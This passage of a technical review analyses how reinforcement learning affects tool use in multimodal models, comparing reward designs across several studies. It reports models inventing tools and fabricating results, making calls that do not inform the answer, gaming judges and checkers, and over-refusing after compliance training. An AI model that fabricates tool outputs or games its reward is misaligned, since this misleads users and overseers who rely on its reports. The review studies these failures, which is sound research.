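*PRIOR* has the comparison that *CodeV* lacks, and its RL stage rewarded nothing except the final answer. A judge model, GPT-6.1-Sol, read tool-using rollouts from the same models just after fine-tuning and again after 32 RL updates. It assessed three things:

- whether the model had a reason to use a tool when it made its first call;
- whether each call used a suitable tool with suitable arguments (a zoom had to include the relevant evidence);
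- whether the model correctly interpreted and used the result when its code ran successfully.

The table shows the percentage that passed before and after RL. Each High demonstration contains at least four tool calls, and LF25 is the subset of High chosen for long reasoning before each call.

| Demonstrations and test | First call justified | Suitable tool and arguments | Code output used correctly |
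|---|---|---|---|
| High, MathVista | 31.2 → 62.5 | 33.3 → 21.5 | 7.7 → 41.9 |
| High, WeMath | 28.1 → 18.2 | 37.6 → 57.1 | 64.3 → 58.5 |
| LF25, MathVista | 34.4 → 46.9 | 34.9 → 35.5 | 16.0 → 71.3 |
| LF25, WeMath | 46.9 → 43.8 | 42.9 → 65.6 | 72.4 → 84.2 |

Eight of the twelve rates rose, though one by only 0.6 points. Correct use of code outputs, the measure closest to faithfulness, rose in three of four cases. If outcome-only RL generally made models misuse what their tools return, most of these rates should have fallen.

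The first number in each cell matters as much as the change, because much of the bad tool use was there before RL began. After fine-tuning on High, the model used only 7.7% of its successful code outputs correctly on MathVista. The LF25 model did about twice as well before RL, with the same base model and demonstrations drawn from the same collection, so the choice of demonstrations affected how much bad tool use there was at that stage.

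These samples are probably small. The appendix explains what each percentage is a share of but doesn't give the counts. Seven of the eight first-call rates match whole numbers out of 32 (31.25%, for instance, is 10 out of 32). The exception, 18.2%, would fit 2 out of 11, 4 out of 22 or 6 out of 33. With samples of 32, High's rise on MathVista would be from 10 justified first calls to 20, which is unlikely to be luck. Its fall on WeMath, from 9 out of 32 to perhaps 2 out of 11, could easily be luck. The code-output rates are harder to assess because one rollout can contribute several outputs.

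The samples before and after RL also cover different questions. Across the whole test suite, High used a tool on 50.6% of questions after fine-tuning and 5.4% after RL. RL may have improved the rates by removing bad calls rather than by teaching the model to make better ones, but that would still mean less unfaithful tool use. On these two benchmarks, about 70% of High's first calls were unjustified before RL. If the same was true of the whole suite, about 35 in every 100 questions had an unjustified first call before RL, while only about five had any call after it.

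None of this tests whether a model uses the information in its crops. The measure of output use covers only code, and the judge decides from the written record, so a model whose answer was already fixed before the code ran could still pass. The paper also doesn't compare the judge's verdicts with human ones.

### Tools that do not exist

The clearest evidence that RL worsens a kind of unfaithfulness concerns invented tools. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "tool hallucination" for when a model makes up a tool or misuses one unrelated to the request. In the terms used earlier, an invented tool is a failure of execution, because the model reports a result from a call that never ran.

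The test, SimpleToolHalluBench, is built around 296 tools. Each request needs one particular tool that the model doesn't have, and the right response is to say that the tool is missing. In one setting, the model has no tools. A user might ask for the current time in a named village, and the model fails if it invents a clock function and makes up the reading. In the other setting, the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator when the user asks about the weather. DeepSeek-R1 judges the responses.

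The team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on SynTool, a set of tool-use problems, following the existing ReCall recipe. They ran one version in which the model reasons in writing before it acts and another in which it calls tools directly. They later trained the reasoning version with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to prefer one response over another. The preferred responses either stated that a tool was missing or used the right tool when it was available.

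| Version of the model | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool | Reward on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| RL without written reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| RL with written reasoning | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |
| RL with written reasoning, then DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

Failures rose as training went on, even as the model got better at its training task. Its score on a multi-turn part of BFCL also rose, from 13.6 to 23.5, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8. A team that checked only those two benchmarks would have seen tool use improve and missed the invented tools.

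Yin and colleagues blame the reasoning step more than RL itself, because the two RL versions had the same data, reward and settings. But the version with reasoning also learned much more, with its reward rising by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other version. Failures with no tool rose eight times as much with reasoning as without. For each 0.01 of added reward, they rose by about 2.4 points with reasoning and 1.1 points without, so reasoning still looks worse on this rough measure, but by a factor of about two.

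The team then trained the same starting model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. Failures again rose in both settings. This is good evidence that RL on one kind of question can change tool behaviour on another, an effect that the equations for a single question leave out. Always giving an answer earns reward in mathematics, where every problem has one, but is harmful when the honest response is to decline.

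To look for a cause inside the network, the researchers also compared its activations before and after the mathematics training, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when two sets of activations match. Similarity stayed above 0.9 on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in some layers on the tool requests. The network's processing of tool requests therefore changed, but the experiment can't show whether the change was specific to tools, because it had no third group of ordinary requests for comparison. Using activations from the late layers, a simple classifier could tell correct responses from hallucinated ones about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

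### Whether supervised fine-tuning does the same

Yin and colleagues also tested models that had learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's output. The first two rows below compare an instruction-tuned model with one of these models of the same family and size. The last two compare the same Qwen3 model with its thinking mode off and on, which involves no training.

| Comparison | Failures with no tool | Failures with an irrelevant tool |
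|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned → R1 imitator | 34.8 → 74.3 | 54.7 → 78.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned → R1 imitator | 62.5 → 96.3 | 99.7 → 100 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 4.1 → 5.4 | 36.2 → 56.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 5.1 → 8.8 | 46.6 → 50.7 |

RL is therefore not the only thing that can increase tool hallucination, but the comparison with the imitators is imprecise. DeepSeek made its Qwen imitator from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics, while the table shows the instruction-tuned model, so imitation is not the only difference between the two. The thinking-mode comparison is better controlled, but some of its effects are tiny. The rise from 4.1% to 5.4%, for example, is four extra failures in 296 requests.

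Qwen3 also invents tools much less often than Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, even with thinking turned on. A model can therefore reason better without often inventing tools, and something about how Qwen3 was made seems to have kept its rate low.

The first version of *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) claimed a causal relationship between reasoning and hallucination. The final version mostly describes the two as associated. This more cautious wording suits the comparisons between models. The RL runs follow one model through its checkpoints, so it is reasonable to say that this training raised the failure rate, although a single starting model is a narrow basis for a general rule.

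The result may not carry over to the two-stage pipeline. Yin and colleagues started RL from an instruction-tuned model without a cold start on tools, so their runs don't show what RL does to tool habits that a cold start has just taught. They also tested a different failure. In their test the tool is missing and the model should decline, while an agent that crops the wrong region has a working tool and uses it badly. If every training problem comes with the tool it needs, RL never rewards declining, which would explain why a model invents tools but not why it crops the wrong region.

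The DPO results suggest that a model can learn to decline. DPO greatly reduced failures, though not to their level before RL, but it also removed almost half of the reward that RL had added. Telling the model in its prompt not to use tools it hadn't been given barely helped, and it still failed 87.5% of the time when it had no tool.

### How much the answer depends on the tool

Guo and colleagues open with the example of an agent asked what a glove in a photograph is made of. The agent writes a program that reloads the photograph and displays it unchanged, then answers. A model without tools answers the same question correctly.

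To find out how typical this is, they ran Thyme and DeepEyesV2 normally and then with a prompt that forbade code. They compared the results on questions where the agent had called a tool in its normal run:

| Agent | Right both ways | Wrong both ways | Right only with tools | Wrong only with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyesV2 | 52.3% | 29.0% | 9.3% | 9.4% |
| Thyme | 71.3% | 20.3% | 4.5% | 4.0% |

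Access to tools corrected about as many answers as it made wrong. It did not change whether DeepEyesV2 answered correctly on 81% of these questions, and for Thyme the figure was 92%.

A reward for the answer can favour good calls only where they change the answer. If the training questions resemble these test questions, the reward gives little guidance about most calls. It then does little to keep tool use faithful, so even a modest influence from a bonus, or from habits learned on other questions, could make tool use less faithful. This claim is more defensible than the original argument about RL because it explains how RL could let faithfulness decline without implying that it must.

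Guo and colleagues also trained a comparison model without any tool calls. They had a larger model rewrite 53,000 of DeepEyesV2's demonstrations as text-only reasoning, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on them, then applied RL with a reward for correct answers. The resulting model scored 83.2 on V\*, against 82.2 for DeepEyesV2 with its tools. Of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved, 93.2% were also solved by at least one of two tool-free alternatives, this model or the agent with code forbidden. The figure for Thyme was 96.0%.

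Those overlap figures are less damning than they look. Two alternatives give two chances to get a question right, and some successes are luck. If each had an independent 75% chance on every question, one or the other would solve 94% of them. Thyme's figure also mostly compares text with text, because it counts every problem the agent solved, whether or not it called a tool. The analysis of tool calls on photographs covers 2,195 samples for DeepEyesV2, which calls a tool almost every time, and only 255 for Thyme. That suggests Thyme used a tool on about 12% of those questions, which is roughly consistent with Hou and colleagues' finding that it seldom does.

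In another experiment, Guo and colleagues edited finished trajectories, either blanking out only the tool's result or deleting only the call, and let the model answer again. On photographs, DeepEyesV2 with a blank result matched its normal run, right or wrong, on 90.0% of questions. With the result but no call, it matched on 82.8%, almost the same as with no tools at all (82.9%). So the text of the call seems to affect this agent's answers more than the returned image does. This doesn't prove that the agent ignores its images, because the call contains the model's own code, which can include useful information such as where the object is. Thyme matched its normal run on 99% of questions with either edit.

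The study tested both agents after training had finished, so it can't show which stage led them to make unnecessary calls. Ma and colleagues followed models through RL, but only with a tool for cropping and zooming. Neither study shows RL turning useful calls into useless ones.

### Models with undisclosed training

Yin and colleagues took their question from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in 2025. They cite OpenAI's system card, the safety document published with the model, and an investigation by the research organisation Transluce as signs that stronger reasoning can come with more hallucination. Such reports can show that a widely used model makes things up, but not which part of its training is responsible.

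Independent tests of finished models, such as Gurram's and Soni's, have the same limit. Without the checkpoints from before RL, they can't show whether RL made fabrication more or less common. For example, a model that fabricates results in 10% of traces may have started RL at 30% and improved, while one that fabricates them in 2% may have started at zero and got worse.

The reward may already penalise invented results or score individual tool calls, in which case the finished model provides little evidence about outcome-only RL. Comparing a new model with its predecessor doesn't isolate the effect of RL, because developers often change the pretraining data, the demonstrations and the tools at the same time. The program around the model can also cause unfaithful tool use, as it often did in Gurram's tests.

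A developer could separate these causes by running the same test, with the same tools and prompts, on its checkpoints from just before and just after RL. Outsiders can do this only if the intermediate checkpoints are public or they repeat the training themselves, so the evidence on cause comes almost entirely from open models with a few billion parameters. The models most people use have had much more RL than any of these.

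## Rewarding the tool step as well as the answer

An outcome-only reward gives a rollout the same score whether it crops the collar or empty pavement, as long as the answer is right. Hou and colleagues trained *CodeV* with tool-aware policy optimization (TAPO), which keeps GRPO's sampling and group comparison but changes each rollout's reward to distinguish between the two crops.

### How TAPO scores a rollout

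The reward has two parts:

$$R(\tau)=\lambda_{\text{acc}}\,r_{\text{acc}}(\tau)+\lambda_{\text{tool}}\,r_{\text{tool}}(\tau),\qquad r_{\text{tool}}(\tau)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}s_k .$$

Here $r_{\text{acc}}$ measures whether the final answer is correct, $K$ is the number of times the model ran code, and $s_k$ is the score of the $k$-th output. The team keeps $\lambda_{\text{tool}}$ smaller than $\lambda_{\text{acc}}$, so a correct answer counts for more than a good crop.

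A judge model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, supplies $s_k$. It sees the question, the output and simple facts such as coordinates, but not the reasoning or code of the model being trained. The team first tried judging the reasoning and code directly, but found this brittle and expensive. Hiding them also prevents the model from raising its score by describing a bad crop persuasively. For perception questions, the judge is instructed to give 1 if the output clearly contains at least one object mentioned in the question, 0.5 for a partial match and 0.25 for no match. Measuring the crop's overlap with a hand-drawn box would remove the need for a judge, but would require people to draw the boxes.

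The model gets a negative score for misusing the tool, such as by saving the image unchanged as a kind of scratchpad, giving invalid coordinates, repeating a crop that changes nothing, or causing avoidable errors. On questions that don't call for a visual search, such as some counting and captioning tasks, the team keeps the tool score close to zero and applies only the penalties. Otherwise the model could earn reward for crops it didn't need.

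### The collar question with a tool-step reward

For illustration, suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a good crop is worth 0.5. The last column uses the judge's actual scale, on which a crop that misses still scores 0.25.

| Rollout | Advantage, answer only | Reward with tool step | Advantage | Advantage if a miss scores 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: good crop, right | +0.25 | 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.47 |
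| B: pavement crop, right | +0.25 | 1 | 0 | +0.09 |
| C: no tool call, right | +0.25 | 1 | 0 | −0.03 |
| D: good crop, wrong | −0.75 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.53 |

Rollout A now stands out, and the pavement crop in B no longer gains probability. The good crop in D still loses probability, though less than before.

These results depend on the weight $w$ given to a good crop. B's advantage is $(1-2w)/4$ and D's is $(2w-3)/4$. With a weight of 0.2, B's useless crop still has an advantage of +0.15. D's good crop is penalized unless $w$ is at least 1.5, which would make a good crop worth more than a right answer.

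The last column shows a side effect of the judge's scale. A useless crop earns slightly more than no crop, so the 0.25 acts as a small bonus for calling the tool. Hou and colleagues criticise such bonuses, but this one may have helped keep the model using the tool.

TAPO averages a rollout's scores into one number and gives every token in the rollout the same advantage, although the paper describes the rewards as step-level. If a rollout contains one good crop and one bad one, training makes both more probable or both less probable. TAPO changes which rollouts score well, and it also lets the model learn from more questions. When all eight answers are right, an outcome-only reward produces no update, but TAPO can still favour the rollouts with better crops.

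### What the reward did for CodeV's accuracy

The team started from the same cold-start checkpoint each time and varied the reward. The consistency reward resembles Thyme's.

| Reward | Reasoning | Perception |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 51.2 | 67.5 |
| Accuracy and consistency | 50.4 | 67.6 |
| TAPO with GPT-5-nano as judge | 52.4 | 68.7 |
| TAPO with Qwen2.5-VL-32B as judge (CodeV) | 54.2 | 69.7 |

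The accuracy-only run drifted towards text-only reasoning. The consistency reward made almost no difference to accuracy, but the full method scored 3.0 points higher on reasoning and 2.2 points higher on perception than the accuracy-only run.

The only stated difference between the last two rows is the judge, yet it accounts for 1.8 points of the 3.0-point gain on reasoning. Nearly all of that comes from one benchmark, MathVision, where the score rose from 23.7 to 33.6. Four of the other five reasoning scores fell slightly. Math problems seldom require finding small details, so better cropping probably doesn't explain the jump. Variation between training runs could explain part of it, since the team reports only one score for each reward.

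The perception gains are smaller but more even, with all four scores rising by 1.2 to 2.9 points. On V\*, the benchmark closest to the collar question, the difference is about four questions out of 191. The ablation therefore modestly supports the claim that rewarding crops improves answers.

### Paying for tool use only when the answer is right

DeepEyes also rewards tool use, but only in rollouts that end in a right answer. Dong, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning*, write its reward as

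$$R=R_{\text{answer}}+R_{\text{format}}+\mathbb{1}[\text{answer right}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{at least one tool call}],$$

where each $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the collar example, leaving out the format term, A and B each earn 2, C earns 1 and D earns nothing. The advantages are +0.75, +0.75, −0.25 and −1.25. This bonus discourages direct answers and makes the pavement crop just as attractive as the good one.

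The argument for the condition is that a model shouldn't be rewarded for steps that led to a wrong answer. Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026) give this reason in *Guided by Trajectories* for a similar rule in their method, AutoTraj.

In *FaithEyes*, Wang and colleagues take the opposite view. Their tool reward is

$$r_{\text{tool}}=1-\frac{n_{\text{fail}}+n_{\text{unhelpful}}}{n_{\text{tool}}},$$

where $n_{\text{tool}}$ is the number of calls, $n_{\text{fail}}$ is the number that crashed or returned nothing, and $n_{\text{unhelpful}}$ is the number whose images a judge found unhelpful. A rollout with one crash, one miss and one good crop scores a third. The model receives this reward, with a weight of 0.2, whether or not its answer is right.

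When Wang and colleagues gave the reward for the tool step only if the answer was right, the share of calls that failed to run spiked twice, peaking at about 18%. The number of calls then fell towards zero and never recovered. When this reward didn't depend on the answer, the failure rate stayed low and the model settled at about one call per question. The researchers attribute the collapse to hard questions, where a model that can't find the right answer earns no more for careful code than for broken code, so training does nothing to keep the code working.

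The earlier equation for tool use suggests a second cause. If every call is helpful, giving the bonus $b$ only when the answer is correct changes the last factor from $q_{\text{tool}}+b-q_{\text{text}}$ to $(1+b)\,q_{\text{tool}}-q_{\text{text}}$.

Suppose the model is right 30% of the time with the tool and 40% without it, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. An unconditional bonus of 0.2 for using the tool raises the average reward with the tool to 0.5, compared with 0.4 without it, so tool use grows. If the model gets the bonus only when its answer is correct, the bonus adds just 0.06 on average, and the total of 0.36 is still below 0.4.

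This may also explain why DeepEyes kept cropping under a conditional bonus. The DeepEyes bonus is as large as the reward for the answer, so $b=1$ and the tool-using rollouts in this example earn 0.6 on average. Its cropping tool is also easier to operate than a Python interpreter. The FaithEyes experiment is good evidence against a small conditional bonus for a model that writes code, but it doesn't show that every conditional bonus fails.

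Rewarding tool use after a wrong answer helps the model learn to look in the right place before it can answer the question, but it can also reinforce the judge's mistakes. Wang and colleagues divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation. If all four answers in a group are wrong and two rollouts contain good crops, the rewards are 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the scaled advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Two right answers and two wrong ones would give the same advantages. The judge's verdict therefore has as much influence in such a group as a correct answer would have, despite its small weight, and the answer reward does not correct the verdict if it is mistaken.

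### What FaithEyes gained from its reward

In FaithEyes, the model judges its own crops. Given a different prompt, it looks at the question and the crop and states whether the crop helps and why. The program returns this verdict to the model and discards crops judged unhelpful. A model that cropped the pavement instead of the dog therefore learns that the dog is missing and can try again.

Wang and colleagues removed the verdicts and the reward scaling separately. The last three columns give the Qwen3-VL-235B score described earlier, which is the share of correct tool-using attempts with a helpful image. These scores include images that FaithEyes would normally discard.

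| Version | Perception accuracy | Reasoning accuracy | Helpful, V\* | Helpful, HRBench-4K | Helpful, HRBench-8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4 | 51.3 | 86.7 | 76.2 | 53.1 |
| No verdicts returned | 77.8 | 49.5 | 78.8 | 57.0 | 15.7 |
| Tool reward not scaled by usefulness | 78.1 | 50.2 | 75.5 | 40.8 | 9.8 |
| Neither | 76.1 | 48.4 | 72.2 | 33.5 | 4.6 |
| Full method, 235B judge | 79.7 | 51.2 | 88.3 | 78.6 | 56.2 |

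The first and third rows differ only in the tool-step reward, so they give the most direct evidence that this reward improves crops. On HRBench-8K, the share with a helpful image rose from 9.8% to 53.1%. However, perception accuracy rose by only 1.3 points, so most of the added evidence was for questions the model could already answer.

Compared with CodeV, FaithEyes scored higher on V\* (87.4 against 84.8) and on both HRBench tests, but lower on MathVision (29.9 against 33.6). The team also trained a newer model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Its V\* score rose from 86.4 to 89.9, but its MathVision score fell from 53.9 to 46.1. The cold start lowered the MathVision score to 40.8, and RL recovered part of the loss.

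The team's method for teaching the model to judge images is a weak point, because they assigned labels by position without inspecting the images. If a demonstration had one call, they labelled its image helpful, and if it had two, they labelled the first unhelpful and the second helpful. They then gave Qwen3-VL-235B a hint about each label and had it write a justification. A useless crop in a one-call demonstration would therefore have taught the model to approve useless crops. Using the 235B model as the judge during RL improved the helpful share by only 1.6 to 3.1 points, which suggests that the labelling errors did limited damage.

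### Teaching the tools before the answers

Dong and colleagues' method, ToolsRL, uses the two rewards one after the other instead of adding them together. For the first 200 updates, the model earns reward only for operating its tools correctly and following the format. For the next 200, it earns reward only for the answer and the format. ToolsRL doesn't use a supervised cold start.

The first stage uses known solutions instead of a judge model. The team rotates or flips a document and rewards the model for restoring it. On synthetic charts, they know where each point lies and reward the model for drawing lines or marks nearby. For zooming, they compare the crop with a box around the target:

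$$\text{score}=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+0.1\,FP+FN}.$$

$TP$ is the target area inside the crop, $FN$ is the target area outside it, and $FP$ is the rest of the crop. If the target covers 100 pixels, a 1,000-pixel crop that contains all of it scores 0.69, while a tight crop that cuts off half of it scores 0.67. The formula thus penalizes extra surrounding area much less than missed target area.

Dong and colleagues compared this order with other rewards on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The second column below is a simple average of eleven scores they report.

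| Training | Average | Rotated documents | VisualProbe (small details) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 50.2 | 28.4 |
| Answer reward only | 64.3 | 62.6 | 41.9 |
| Answer reward and conditional bonus | 63.4 | 71.1 | 44.1 |
| Answer and tool rewards together | 62.3 | 58.1 | 41.4 |
| Tool rewards first, then answer reward | 67.8 | 77.3 | 46.5 |

Using both rewards at once gave a lower average than using the answer reward alone. Dong and colleagues found that models trained this way often went back to reasoning in text. A combined reward did work in *CodeV* and *FaithEyes*, but both of those models first had supervised training on hundreds of thousands of examples. The first stage of ToolsRL probably serves as a cold start, with rewards in place of demonstrations.

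Two tests, one with rotated documents and one with shrunken infographics, account for two-thirds of the two-stage order's improvement over the answer reward alone, so the gain is less general than it appears from the average. The model had trained on documents rotated in the same way as those in the first test. It also received 200 more updates than the answer-only version, and the team doesn't report a longer answer-only run.

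During the second stage, the model kept making three to five calls per question, even though training no longer rewarded calls and applied no KL penalty. In *PRIOR*, by contrast, tool use fell sharply in models that did worse with their tools. Here the tool may have remained useful, since a sideways document is easier to read after rotation. Dong and colleagues don't measure how often the calls returned relevant evidence, so the continued calls don't show that the tool use was faithful.

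In the first stage, the model also learned to declare the original image correct without rotating anything when the training set included upright documents. Training only on altered documents removed this shortcut and raised accuracy on rotated documents from 67.1% to 79.4%. Rewarding the best call anywhere in a rollout led to many redundant calls, so the team based half the reward on the best call and half on the image that the model named in its answer.

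### A reward learned from repaired traces

AutoTraj deals with search and code, where a correct tool call is harder to define than a correct crop. Gong and colleagues generated 20,000 trajectories for 10,000 questions. They kept 5,938 good ones and asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to rewrite the rest, which produced 7,178 acceptable repairs. The cold start used both groups. The team also trained a reward model on pairs consisting of an original trajectory and its repair, with the loss

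$$-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(q,\tau^{+})-r_\phi(q,\tau^{-})\big),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$, $q$ is the question, $\tau^{+}$ is the repair and $\tau^{-}$ is the original. The loss falls as the model scores the repair further above the original. During RL, the score counts with a weight of 0.2, and only if the answer earns some credit.

Across nine benchmarks, AutoTraj averaged 34.4, compared with 30.3 for the same pipeline without the learned reward. Nearly three-quarters of this gain comes from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, which have 30 problems each. AutoTraj solved seven problems from 2024 and three from 2025, while the comparison model solved one from each year. Eight extra problems are too few to show that the learned reward improves reasoning in general.

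The evidence for repairing traces is weaker still. Removing the repaired traces lowered the average on the four benchmarks in that comparison from 28.84 to 28.77, although Gong and colleagues describe the drop as significant.

The reward may also measure the wrong thing. The team graded trajectories with right answers by giving 40% of the weight to the absence of words such as "maybe" and "recheck", 30% to brevity and 30% to the absence of repetition. None of these criteria tests whether the tool output supports the answer. A model could raise its score by hiding its doubts, including useful ones about a search result. AutoTraj's trajectories average 251 tokens, compared with 1,079 for Tool-Star, a similar system. Gong and colleagues interpret this as efficiency, but it could also result from the model learning to maximize the reward.

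Their main safeguard is to give the trajectory reward only if the answer earns some credit, but this condition is loose. For answers in words, credit depends on overlap with the reference, so "New Delhi" gets half credit when the right answer is "New York", and that is enough to qualify. The team caps the total reward at 3, and the answer is worth at most 1, so a high trajectory score could in principle outweigh the difference between a partly right answer and a fully right one.

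### Multiplying the parts of a tool call's score

Liu (2026), in *ToolRLA*, trained a 14-billion-parameter model to help financial advisers by calling internal databases. Despite the similar name, this method is separate from ToolRL and ToolsRL. Its score for correct tool use is a product:

$$R_{\text{cor}}=S_{\text{name}}\times S_{\text{comp}}\times S_{\text{acc}}.$$

$S_{\text{name}}$ is 0 if the model invents a tool and 1 otherwise, $S_{\text{comp}}$ is the share of required tools that it called, and $S_{\text{acc}}$ measures the accuracy of the parameters. If the model makes the required calls perfectly but also calls a tool that doesn't exist, the product of the three is 0, while their average would be 0.67.

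The total reward also includes terms for format and for avoiding unnecessary steps, and it subtracts 10 if the output breaks a financial rule. When the parts of the tool score were multiplied, 15% of tool invocations contained errors after RL. When they were added instead, 22% did, about the same as the 21% from a reward that recorded only success or failure. Partial credit therefore did not help here when one part of the score could compensate for another. In *ToolRL*, partial credit helped two of three models, although the points for names and parameters were added there too.

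These figures come from the developer's own test of 500 queries. The full pipeline, which adds a final stage of preference training, lowered the error rate to 14%.

The reward for avoiding unnecessary steps contains a possible loophole. Liu defines it as

$$R_{\text{eff}}=\max\!\left(0,\ 1-\frac{n-n^{*}}{n^{*}}\right),$$

where $n$ is the number of steps taken and $n^{*}$ is the smallest number needed. If a task needs two calls and the model makes both correctly, correctness and efficiency each contribute 1. If it makes only one, correctness falls to 0.5 but the formula raises efficiency to 1.5, so the total stays at 2. Liu gives the range of this term as 0 to 1, which implies a cap that would close the loophole.

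The model did get around another part of the reward, an automatic checker for forbidden statements such as guarantees of returns. When asked whether a client had made large withdrawals, the RL-trained model reported one and added that she might be losing confidence in the market. This unsupported guess passed the checker. Liu then trained the model on 2,038 preferences from compliance officers, and the share of outputs that broke a rule fell from 12% to 0.8%. The first attempt at this training made the model refuse 8% of queries unnecessarily. About 300 examples that favoured a helpful answer over an overcautious one helped to reduce this to 1.5%.

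### Earning the reward without using the evidence

TAPO and FaithEyes both average the tool reward over calls, which favours making a single crop that is likely to succeed. In FaithEyes, a model that misses the dog with its first crop and finds it with its second gets half the tool reward, while a model that makes one successful crop gets all of it. This discourages repeated crops made only to collect reward, but it also penalises genuine searching in a large photograph. FaithEyes settled at about one call per question. Wang and colleagues regard this as efficient, but a model that had learned to avoid a second crop even when it needed one would also make about one call per question.

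The crop check can also be easy to pass. As in the GPT-4o test described earlier, TAPO's judge gives a crop full marks even if it shows only one of the objects in the question. The team relies on the cold start to teach tight crops and reports that very large or cluttered crops usually fail the check, but the judge's published instructions contain no rule about size. In one rollout that the team presents as unfaithful, the last crop covers 73% of the photograph and shows both objects in the question. It would probably earn the full score under those instructions.

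A model can also call its tools too late to affect its answer. When Dong and colleagues trained a model with the DeepEyes bonus, it often answered first and called its tools afterwards. The bonus requires a call and a right answer, but in either order. A judge that is given only the question and the crop can't detect a late call either. If the model settles on "red" in its reasoning and then crops the collar, it still earns the full tool reward. Showing the judge the reasoning might expose such cases, but it would bring back the problems that led Hou and colleagues to hide it.

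A model may also learn to satisfy the judge while its answers get worse. Wang and colleagues tried weights of 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 for the tool reward. Accuracy was highest at 0.2 and fell at higher weights, most of all on reasoning, while the share of helpful crops hardly improved beyond 0.2. In FaithEyes, RL also trains the model that gives the verdicts, so the model could become more lenient towards itself. The separate 235B judge also rated the crops as better, so leniency can't explain the whole improvement.

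None of these methods directly rewards the model for using what the tool returns. CodeV's reactions to altered crops suggest that a model can come to use crops more when the crops are better, but its reward would be the same if it ignored them. Wang and colleagues found that returning a verdict slightly increased the model's attention to helpful images, but they caution that this doesn't show that the answer depends on those images.

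### What the scoring costs

| Method | Source of the tool-step score | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| TAPO | Separate 32B judge | One verdict for each tool output |
| FaithEyes | The model itself | About 1,500 tokens per verdict, in training and in use |
| ToolsRL | Formulas | Target boxes, orientations and chart coordinates |
| AutoTraj | Learned 7B reward model | Repairs by a 32B model, then scoring during RL |
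| ToolRLA | Rules and test runs of the tools | Annotated solutions and compliance officers' time |

CodeV's RL stage ran for 200 updates, each with 256 questions and eight rollouts per question, for a total of about 410,000 rollouts. If these resembled the finished model's rollouts, most had one or two tool outputs for the judge to score. Hou and colleagues list the cost of the judge among their method's limitations and suggest training a smaller one.

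Wang and colleagues argue that FaithEyes takes less compute to train because a 7B model does the judging, though they still use a 72B model to check consistency and some of the answers. RL took 1,361 GPU-hours for FaithEyes and 288 for CodeV, but these totals can't be compared directly because the teams used different hardware and different numbers of rollouts, and CodeV's figure may not include the judge's compute.

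At inference, FaithEyes used 54% fewer tokens than CodeV on HRBench-8K, including the tokens it spent on its own verdicts. Some of the saving comes from discarding unhelpful images. The comparison also uses the higher of the two conflicting counts of CodeV's tool calls.
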